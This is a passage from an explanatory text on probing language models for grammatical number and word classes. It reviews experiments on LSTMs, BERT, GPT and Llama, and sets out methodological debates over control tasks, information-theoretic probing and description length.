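*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) uses probes to track number from the subject to the verb. The model was an English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained, with two layers of 650 units each. Each layer has a hidden state, a memory cell, a forget gate, an input gate and an output gate, which makes ten components in total. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the LSTM on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb and recorded all ten components at every word. They labelled each recording with the number of the sentence's main verb, then trained one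 probe per component.

They then tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it did the reverse. The table gives the probes' accuracy, averaged over all words and over test sets with different distances and attractor positions.

| Component | Lower layer, right verb | Lower layer, wrong verb | Upper layer, right verb | Upper layer, wrong verb |
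|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Probes on the upper layer score higher throughout, and the probe on its memory cell scores highest, with 0.91 on the sentences that the LSTM got right. On the sentences it got wrong, the same probe scored only 0.65. The number that the probe finds is therefore related to the LSTM's choice of verb. The relation could still be indirect, since a confusing sentence might disturb both the choice and a part of the memory cell that the LSTM never uses.

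Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower at the words in between. The LSTM usually chose the right verb, so it must have kept the number through those words, perhaps in a different form. Suppose that a singular subject puts +1 in the first entry of the memory cell, and that the LSTM moves this value to the second entry at the next word. A probe with weights (1, 0) would read the number at the subject but not afterwards, while one with weights (0, 1) would read it only afterwards. A single probe for all words has to use a compromise between these weights, which can lower its accuracy at some words even though the number is still there.

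To test whether the encoding of number changes over the course of a sentence, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience, the temporal generalization matrix. They took sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6, trained a separate probe on the upper memory cell at each position, and tested every probe at every position. The results form a square grid, with the diagonal holding each probe's accuracy at the position where it was trained. Accuracy would be high across the whole grid if the encoding never changed, but only on the diagonal if it changed at every word.

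The grid for correctly handled sentences lay between these extremes. Probes for positions 1 to 5 worked almost as well at one another's positions, with a slight dip at the attractor, but those for the subject and the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways: a short-lived "surface" form around the subject, and a stable "deep" form that it keeps until the verb. The probe for position 4 worked best across the sentence. At that position, the deep form was clearest in the upper layer's hidden state and memory cell, which encoded it in similar ways.

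The grid for the failed sentences looked different in two places. One was after the attractor, where accuracy dropped below chance. This suggests that the memory cell now tended to hold the attractor's number instead of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM no longer held any information about number, but in that case the probe would have performed at chance, getting half its answers right.

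The other difference appeared much earlier, at the subject and the word after it. Accuracy there was already lower than in the successful sentences, before any attractor. The LSTM had recorded the subject's number badly from the start, so the attractor wasn't the whole cause of these errors. The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Some of the nouns may have been rare or ambiguous in form. The test sets were also small, with between 50 and about 100 sentences each.

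### Correcting number at the subject

If an LSTM chooses the wrong verb form because it encoded the wrong number at the subject, then correcting that encoding should lead it to choose the right form. Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the LSTM just after the subject and applied four probes, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each of its two layers. They shifted these vectors slightly to move each probe's prediction towards the correct label, then let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence.

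The calculation is the same as in training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes. In the worked example, the probe gave a probability of 0.88 for singular. If the subject is really plural, that probability should be 0, and with the logarithmic error defined above, the direction that reduces the error fastest is −0.88 × w. Giulianelli and colleagues used a step size of 0.5, which gives

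new r = (2, 1) − 0.5 × 0.88 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.74, 0.65)

p(singular) = sigmoid(0.6 × 1.74 + 0.8 × 0.65) = 0.83

The correction is small. It doesn't even change this probe's answer, only makes it less confident.

The correction was still enough to change some of the verbs the LSTM predicted. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava's original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. The starting figures are a little below those Gulordava's group reported, and Giulianelli and colleagues could not explain the difference. In "an official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM had scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests". After the correction, the score of "suggests" was almost unchanged, but that of "suggest" had fallen clearly below it. The scores of the words between "estimate" and the verb hardly changed.

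The LSTM also carried the corrected number forward to later words. Probes at those words became more accurate, in some cases increasingly so, including probes on the gates, which nobody had altered directly.

This is much better evidence than the difference between 0.91 and 0.65, because the researchers changed the encoded number and the verb changed with it. The size of the gain is less certain, since only three more of the 41 original sentences were correct. The 369 nonsense sentences provide firmer support, with 18 more correct. The procedure requires the right answer in advance, so it can be used to study the model but not to improve its writing on new text.

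### Number in neighbouring words

Giulianelli's LSTM has to carry number from word to word. A transformer can look back at the subject directly, so it might not need to store the subject's number anywhere else. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) tested whether it does so anyway. They built five-word sentences like "the lawyer questioned the judge" and trained probes to predict the number of "lawyer", or of "judge", from each word's hidden state.

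Klafka and Ettinger's sentences leave out the clues to number found in natural text. All verbs in the number tasks are in the past tense, so they don't show number, and "the" never changes either. They checked this with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Probes on GloVe vectors performed at chance for every word except the noun whose number was being tested. So if a probe can find the number of "lawyer" from a model's vector for "questioned", the model must have added that information to the vector.

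They trained each probe on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 1,000. The probes used hidden states from the final or near-final layers of BERT, the next-word transformer GPT, and ELMo, which combines LSTMs that process the sentence in opposite directions. GPT provides another check because it processes "the" before "lawyer", so its hidden state at the first word can't contain the subject's number. The probe was at chance there, but from the subject onwards it could identify the subject's number almost perfectly at every word. In BERT and ELMo, probes could identify it at all five words, including the initial "the", though less accurately at the object noun.

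The object's number was also easy to read across the sentence in BERT, and everywhere except at the subject noun in ELMo. In GPT, the probe for the object's number did poorly even at "judge", and the vector for "judge" contained more information about "lawyer" than about "judge". The final layer of a next-word model has to predict the next word, which may leave less room for information about the current one, but this does not explain why the subject's number remained. A researcher who looked only at GPT's final vector for "judge" might have concluded that the model did not encode whether the word was singular.

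Other features were spread less evenly across the sentence. A probe could read the gender of a noun like "waitress" almost perfectly from BERT's vector for that noun, but was right only about 75% of the time from the vectors for the other words. Word identity was even harder to read. A probe that had to pick the subject out of 30 candidates did far better than chance at many words, but well below 100%. Klafka and Ettinger used only 100 target nouns and do not report keeping the test nouns out of training, so the number probe could in principle have identified the noun and memorised its number. But number was easier to read than identity, so memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the number results.

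In a follow-up, Klafka and Ettinger moved the words further apart, as in "the lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The pattern stayed much the same, except that ELMo had lost some information about the subject's number by the time it reached "judge". They take this as evidence that the spread of number isn't just an effect of short distances. But a plural subject in their example would need "were" instead of "was", so the later words could get the number from this verb and not from "lawyer".

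### Newer models and other languages

The experiments above used models that are small and old by current standards. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 transformers, from BERT to models with up to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, one probe predicted a word's inflection (its grammatical form in the sentence), and another predicted its lemma (the dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked").

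For English, the inflection probe had eight possible labels: singular and plural for nouns, three verb forms and three adjective forms. Always predicting "singular" would be right 36% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct for linear probes at five depths in four of the models.

| Model | Probe | Input end | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
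| | Word identity | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | Inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| | Word identity | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Inflection | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| | Word identity | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| | Word identity | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

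Classifiers can easily read a word's inflection from every layer. Its identity becomes harder to read towards the output, though less so in Llama than in the older models. Instruction tuning made almost no difference. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these limit which words can follow, and lose a word's identity as its vector comes to reflect the context. They also point out that the identity classifier has a harder task, since it must choose among thousands of words, many of them rare.

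For the two labels that matter most here, accuracy averaged over layers was 97% to 99% (plural nouns) and 96% to 98% (singular nouns) in the 14 models for which Li and Subramani break down the results. Accuracy for third-person singular verbs such as "runs", which were much rarer in the data, ranged from 77% to 96%.

A feature can be easy to read even if it accounts for very little of the variation between hidden states. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of that variation, because a few entries take enormous values. The inflection probe was still right 95.9% of the time in that layer. Since a probe can give a large weight to a small difference, its accuracy doesn't measure how prominent number is in the model.

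Average accuracy in the other languages was above 90% at most depths, except in Turkish, where it was mostly between 80% and 90%. The Chinese average is almost no evidence that the probes can read number, because Chinese rarely marks plurals on nouns and the test set contained only 3 plural nouns and 3,947 singular ones. In the two smaller Qwen models, linear probes classified those three plurals correctly only 3% of the time, averaged over layers, but errors on three nouns barely lower the overall accuracy.

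Li and Subramani also shifted hidden states from one inflection towards another, such as from singular to plural, by adding the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. In most models this changed the probe's prediction in 98% to 100% of cases. Unlike Giulianelli and colleagues, they didn't check whether the models' word choices changed, so the result shows only that the probe responds to the shift.

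Li and Subramani's most puzzling result comes from following two models through training. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe could already read inflection easily at the first checkpoint, after a single training step, when the model had learned almost nothing from text. This may be partly because the same words appeared in the probe's training and test sets, since Li and Subramani do not report keeping them separate. Even in a nearly random network, each word has its own distinctive vector, so a probe can memorise which vectors belong to plural nouns. When they subtracted the probe's accuracy on a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary, the remaining score started lower and rose quickly over the first few checkpoints.

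## Checking that the classifier's success means something

If a probe can read inflection from Pythia after a single training step, its score cannot be due to what the model learned from text, so high accuracy needs an explanation. In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon mention the common criticism that, because probing involves training a classifier, a good result may come from the classifier rather than the language model.

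A number probe could succeed for several other reasons. It could memorise words one by one, as the probes on Pythia may have done. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes this risk for parts of speech, where a probe may learn that "walk" is a verb, whatever its role in the sentence. It could use a cue that usually accompanies the plural, such as the suffix "-s" or a preceding "these". A powerful probe could also learn the task itself. Even if the hidden states only recorded the words of a sentence in order, such a probe could learn to identify the subject and its number, given enough training examples.

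### Baselines

The simplest comparison is with a rule that always gives the most common label. This comparison matters most when the labels are unbalanced. On Li and Subramani's Chinese nouns, answering "singular" every time would be right 99.9% of the time. Conneau and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their labels. They also estimated a ceiling for the probe's score. Their labels came from an automatic parser, and when one of the researchers checked 200 sentences by hand, the parser had the subject's number right in only 88%. A probe that always found the true number would score about 88%, and a much higher score would mean that it had partly learned the parser's mistakes.

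Researchers compare a model's hidden states with fixed word vectors, such as GloVe's, to find out what the model adds from context. "Keys" is always plural, so its fixed vector can already encode its number. Conneau and colleagues averaged the fixed vectors of all the words in each sentence, which discards word order. A classifier using these averages still identified the subject's number much better than one using word counts, because the nouns in a sentence often share a number. A probe on a vector for the whole sentence has to outperform the classifier using averages before its success is evidence that the model identified the subject.

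An untrained model is a network of the same design with random weights. It mixes information from neighbouring words but has learned nothing about them. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained part-of-speech probes on several LSTMs and found that an untrained one was only three percentage points behind the best trained one. They suspected that the probes recognised neighbouring words in the hidden states and memorised which tags went with which combinations. Two results support this. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, the best trained model lost only two points, whereas the untrained one did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag. Probes trained to identify a neighbouring word also did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The comparison with an untrained model therefore matters most when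 the probe has a lot of training data, and it is worth repeating with little.

Testing on unseen nouns does not remove cues in a word's spelling. A probe that had learned to treat nouns ending in -s as plural would do well on most new nouns. Only nouns whose ending doesn't match their number, such as "children", "police" and "news", would reveal that it relied on spelling. Cues from determiners are easier to remove, because "the" goes with both singular and plural nouns.

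### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. In a control task, the researcher gives each word form a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. For number, a coin toss might label "key" plural and "cabinets" singular in every sentence. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

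Here is a calculation with invented numbers. A test set contains 1,000 nouns, 900 of which also occur in the training set. A probe with a perfect memory would get those 900 control labels right and guess half of the other 100, so it would score 95%. Suppose that a linear probe gets 950 nouns right on number and 650 on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer gets 960 and 910:

linear probe: 95% − 65% = 30 points

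probe with a hidden layer: 96% − 91% = 5 points

The probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 96% is weaker evidence about the hidden states. The control score shows only that the probe could have memorised labels on the real task, and it may not have done so. If the training and test sets had no nouns in common, every probe would score about 50% on the control task, and selectivity would add no information beyond accuracy. Control tasks are useful when the same words appear in both sets, as they do in ordinary text.

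Hewitt and Liang trained probes on hidden states from ELMo's first LSTM layer to tag English parts of speech, using 45 tags and almost 40,000 training sentences. For the control task, they assigned each word a tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags were. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the difference in percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
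|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by a tenth of a point and lowered selectivity by more than twenty. A probe with a hidden layer of ten units was much more selective than the 1,000-unit probe and almost as accurate. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not help here. Linear probes can also memorise, since the one tested here got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

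The probes also made different errors. The one with 1,000 hidden units often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun. If so, the probe constructed a category that the model itself may not represent.

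Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to recognise there. An untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6, which suggests that probes there relied more on recognising words.

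A control task only tests whether a probe has memorised words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it as the baseline for probes in 2026, and treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. That is too generous for number, because a probe that relied on the suffix "-s" would also be highly selective, doing well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

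Other shortcuts need their own controls. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones. A researcher who suspected that a number probe relied on determiners could similarly shuffle the labels among nouns with the same determiner.

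### The case for the most accurate probe

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before seeing the hidden state R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. The information R contains about T is the difference between them. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average error in bits is never below it, apart from sampling error, so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a minimum for the information. If singular and plural are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit, and a simple probe with an error of 0.3 bits shows that the hidden states contain at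 least 0.7 bits about number. If a larger probe reduces the error to 0.1 bits, they contain at least 0.9. The better probe always gives the closer estimate, so on this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the structure in the hidden states.

Under this definition, a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about the subject's number as the sentence does. They can't contain more, because the model computes them from the sentence. They don't contain less, because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. We therefore know that BERT contains the subject's number before anyone trains a probe, and the same would be true of an untrained network that gave different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude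 that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting for selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In response to the "Systems" errors, they argue that complex probes are less likely to mislead because they make fewer errors overall. This does not fully answer Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe learns some distinctions itself instead of finding them in the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection. The probe it tested scored 74.48% on a control task and looked like the least selective of those compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Hidden states that make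 words easy to recognise would also make a control task easier.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows why assuming a perfect probe is a poor guide to practice. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, in eleven languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five. In Basque the estimated gain was −0.06 bits, although in theory it cannot be negative. They explain that their probes had too little training data to extract all the information. So even with the strongest probes they could train, the result depended on how hard the information was to extract.

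They conceded that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and said that future work should define "ease of extraction" properly, which they did not attempt. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, went further and said that the earlier analysis had failed to account for limited data. They noted that with unlimited data and computation, "there is no point in using pre-trained functions". Hewitt and Liang had already conceded that simple probes can miss something. Their most accurate probes for finding the word that each word depends on had hidden layers, and they accepted that one might choose such a probe despite its lower selectivity.

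### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. Without a probe, she needs one bit to send each singular or plural label. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, she needs −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero if the probe is confident and right. Bob also needs the probe, so the description length includes the bits needed to communicate it.

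One way to account for that cost is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on it, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the blocks contain 100, 300 and 600 nouns. The first costs 100 bits. If the probe then needs 0.4 bits per noun for the second block and 0.1 for the third, the description length is

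100 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.1 = 280 bits

compared with 1,000 bits without a probe. On a control task the probe learns slowly, because each word's label is a separate fact. If it needed 1 bit per noun for the second block and 0.8 for the third, the total would be 880 bits. Even if it eventually reached a similar accuracy on both tasks, the description lengths would differ greatly.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The table shows the percentage correct and the description length in thousands of bits.

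| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Length, real tags | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but it needed almost twice as many bits for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them, while description length never did. In a second experiment, description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. Replacing the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones lowered first-layer accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the description length from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

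Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. An encrypted message contains everything that the original does, yet it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

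H_V(T | R) is the average error, in bits, of the best predictor in V that is given the hidden state, and H_V(T) is the average error of the best one that is not. V-information is how much the hidden state reduces this error. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

The model imagined earlier gives two entries, C and D, the same sign for a singular subject and opposite signs for a plural one. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit, because C and D together determine the number. But no linear probe can then get its average error below 1 bit, so the V-information for linear probes is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. If a later layer multiplied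 C by D and stored the result, the V-information for linear probes would rise to 1 bit, even though the product adds no new information about the sentence.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a good answer to Pimentel and colleagues in *Conditional probing*. They accept that hidden states have no more mutual information with a label than the sentence has, but conclude that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate, because it doesn't reflect what a model does to make a property accessible.

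Hewitt and colleagues also improved the comparison with fixed word vectors. A hidden state that recorded number only for nouns like "sheep", whose form doesn't show it, would score worse than the fixed vectors, even though it contained information they lack. They train one probe on the fixed vector alone and another on the fixed vector and the hidden state together. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the hidden state adds. For parts of speech in ELMo, the usual comparison gave the first layer an advantage of 0.20 bits over the fixed vectors and the second layer 0.16. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of what the second layer seemed to lose was therefore information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

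A researcher still has to choose a type of probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and they deliberately do not say which type is correct. They point out that description length requires the same choice, while V-information ignores how many examples a probe needs. Pimentel and Cotterell's alternative depends on the number of examples. They found that with very few examples, a probe made worse predictions using BERT's long vectors than it would have made by ignoring them. A linear probe is a sensible first choice for grammatical number because neurons in the model's later layers also start by taking weighted sums of the hidden state.

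### Probe scores and grammatical choices

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something the model does not use. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better probe scores also make better grammatical choices. They trained three kinds of linear probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes had to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The best known, the structural probe, transforms the hidden states so that the distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the tree. Agarwal and colleagues then scored the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs.

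None of the probes' scores predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation between models, which could be due to chance. Models from which it recovered better trees were very slightly worse at subject-verb agreement, though this was not significant either. Two of the probes predicted accuracy on pronouns like "himself" and "themselves". But a control probe that had learned only how similar words are in GloVe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is poor evidence of a real connection.

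Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets, two of which tested agreement. In "the guests who conceal every waiter donate", for example, the probe should link "guests" to "donate". They compared whether the probe found the important link with whether the model chose correctly in the minimal pair. In three of the four sets, for most models, both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time. Unrelated results would match about as often. If the probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model independently chose correctly in 60%, both would succeed in 36% and both would fail in 16%, so their results would match in 52%.

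These probes recover trees rather than number. The link between "guests" and "donate" does not indicate whether "guests" is plural, and a model could choose "donate" because it has stored that the subject is plural, without having a tree that a linear probe can find. The study is therefore not evidence that number probes are unrelated to the choice of verb. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the two were related in one LSTM, where number probes were much less accurate on sentences for which the model chose the wrong verb.

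The study does give a reason not to infer from a high probe score that a model handles agreement well, even when the probe is for number. Number probes may also be poor at predicting which of several models handles agreement best. Li and Subramani's noun scores were close to perfect in every model for which they reported scores by label, so the scores vary too little to explain much difference in agreement between models.

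Only experiments that change a model's representation of number can settle whether the model relies on it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result makes this question unnecessary, but the result could occur even if models do rely on number. If every model stored number equally well and relied on it for every verb, probe scores would hardly vary between models and could not predict accuracy.

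## Testing for proper nouns, common nouns and other word classes

A model's choice of verb form can test whether it represents number, but English verbs do not vary with most other noun categories. "Mary sleeps" and "the cat sleeps" have the same verb form, so a model could get every verb right without distinguishing names from common nouns. Researchers therefore also train probes on a model's vectors, look at which words the model predicts for a blank, teach it an invented word and test where it will accept that word, or measure which words have similar vectors.

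### Names and common nouns

Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016), in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, tested whether a word's class can be predicted from the words around it. They computed one fixed vector for each word in the British National Corpus, which contains about 98 million words, using only the two words on either side of each occurrence. They trained a linear classifier to sort the 10,000 most frequent words into 16 classes and tested it on 17,000 rarer words. It correctly classified 88% of the proper nouns and labelled 9% as common nouns.

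The errors were mostly relatively rare names, such as "Luftwaffe", "Stonehenge" and "Himalayas". Kutuzov and colleagues guess that the corpus had too few examples of them, and that names of places and organisations often follow "the", unlike names of people. The second guess can't explain every error, since "Stonehenge" takes no article. If they are right about the article, the classifier relied partly on the absence of "the".

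Before computing the vectors, they joined each word to the part of speech that an automatic tagger had given it, so the surname "Brown" and the colour "brown" had separate vectors. The tagger had already separated the names from the common nouns, so the 88% shows that the two groups have different neighbours, but not that a model trained on plain text would separate them. In a second experiment without tags, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of the words in ordinary sentences, averaged over all classes.

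Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, used vectors computed from 100 billion words of news, all in lower case, so capital letters could not help to identify names. They compared names of particular things, such as "Mumbai", with words for categories, such as "city". A classifier received two vectors and had to decide whether the first represented a member of the category represented by the second. Half the pairs were true, like "Mumbai – city", and the rest were false in one of four ways. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier accepts all the true pairs and none of the false ones. Accepting every pair would score 0.67.

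| False pairs | Linear classifier | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed (city – Mumbai) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two names (Mumbai – Vicksburg) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wrong category (Mumbai – statesman) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong but similar category (Mumbai – residential area) | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The classifier can reject the first two kinds of false pair just by distinguishing names from categories, which is easy even for a linear classifier. Rejecting the other two kinds requires information about which category Mumbai belongs to. A linear classifier scores each vector separately and adds the two scores, so it can detect whether the first word looks like a name and the second like a category, but not whether the name belongs to that category.

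Gupta and colleagues kept every word in the test pairs out of the training pairs. Without this precaution, memorisation raised the score of a network with two hidden layers from 0.91 to 0.99 on pairs of names and from 0.69 to 0.83 on the hardest pairs.

A model may represent "Darcy" as a name without distinguishing Darcy from other characters. Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, used 59 novels to test whether models' vectors distinguish individual characters. They computed a vector for each character from each half of the novel, and did the same for an equal number of frequent common nouns. They then checked whether each first-half vector was most similar to the second-half vector for the same character or noun. For BERT and ELMo, they masked the name or noun so that the vector could reflect only its context. Names were harder to match than common nouns in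 every model, and matching became harder as the number of characters grew.

The result does not mean that these models confuse names with common nouns, and it may not be specific to names. All the names belonged to people in the same story, while the common nouns could be as different as "hound" and "letter". A fairer test would have compared "Darcy" and "Bingley" with "the butler" and "the coachman".

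### Names as attractors

English verbs don't mark whether their subject is a name, but a name can affect which verb a model chooses. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used 600 sentences per condition to test the LSTM that Gulordava's group had trained. The table shows how often the LSTM preferred the correct verb form.

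| Sentence | Correct |
|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2% |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% |
| The boy near Pat greets the guy | 99.3% |
| The boys near Pat greet the guy | 68.9% |

After a plural subject, a singular name caused almost four times as many errors as a singular common noun. Distance can't explain this, because "near Pat" is one word shorter than "near the car". A general preference for singular verbs can't explain it either. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this LSTM defaults to plural verb forms, because "greet" is also the infinitive and therefore more frequent than "greets". That default should have made errors less likely in "the boys near Pat greet".

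The cause is unknown. The word "the" in "near the car" signals that another noun follows, which might help the LSTM keep track of the subject's number, whereas "Pat" has no such cue before it. The LSTM was also trained on Wikipedia, where a name is often the subject of a singular verb right after it. The difference may also have nothing to do with names as such, since a person can greet someone but a car can't, and the common nouns in this condition were all what Lakretz and colleagues call location nouns. They used only ten names, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result ("pat" is also a verb).

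Three more sentence types would help separate these explanations. If "the boys near the woman" caused as many errors as "the boys near Pat", the problem would be that the attractor is a person. If "the boys near Paris" caused as many, the problem would be either the name or the missing article. "The boys near the Thames" contains a name with an article, so a similar number of errors there would suggest that the name is the problem, and fewer would suggest the missing article.

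### Nouns and verbs

Nouns and verbs often have different endings, and in German all nouns begin with a capital letter, so a probe can tell them apart by spelling alone. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula Nearly Rasa*, took unusual care to prevent this. Their LSTMs read text one letter at a time, in lower case and without spaces. For the German probe they chose only nouns and verbs ending in *-en*, such as *Westen* ("west") and *stehen* ("to stand"), and for the Italian probe only those ending in *-re*. They trained each probe on 20 words and tested it on the other 980.

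They also trained a comparison network to copy single words, which taught it spelling but nothing about context. Probes on this network were right 65.1% of the time in German and 82.8% in Italian, compared with 89.0% and 95.0% for the language models. The Italian result shows that even among words with the same ending, the remaining letters were usually enough to predict the answer. The language models still learned something more from context, especially in German.

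The spelling of an invented word gives no clue to its word class. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, gave BERT two new words, each in a single sentence, such as "A [first word] needs two people" and "She [second word] at the group". They trained only the starting vectors of the two words and kept all of BERT's other weights fixed. They then tested BERT on new sentences, where the first word should be more probable than the second in "sitting in the [blank]" and less probable in "the colonel [blank] us to a hotel". Random choice would give 50% accuracy.

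| Classes of the two words | Correct |
|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% |

Some of these averages combine unequal results. When the new words were an adjective and an adverb, BERT was right in 81.8% of the sentences that needed the adverb but only 60.6% of those that needed the adjective, so its choices partly reflected a bias toward the new adverb. It also learned slowly, reaching its best scores after an average of 51 passes over the two sentences, whereas English speakers often need to hear a new word only once.

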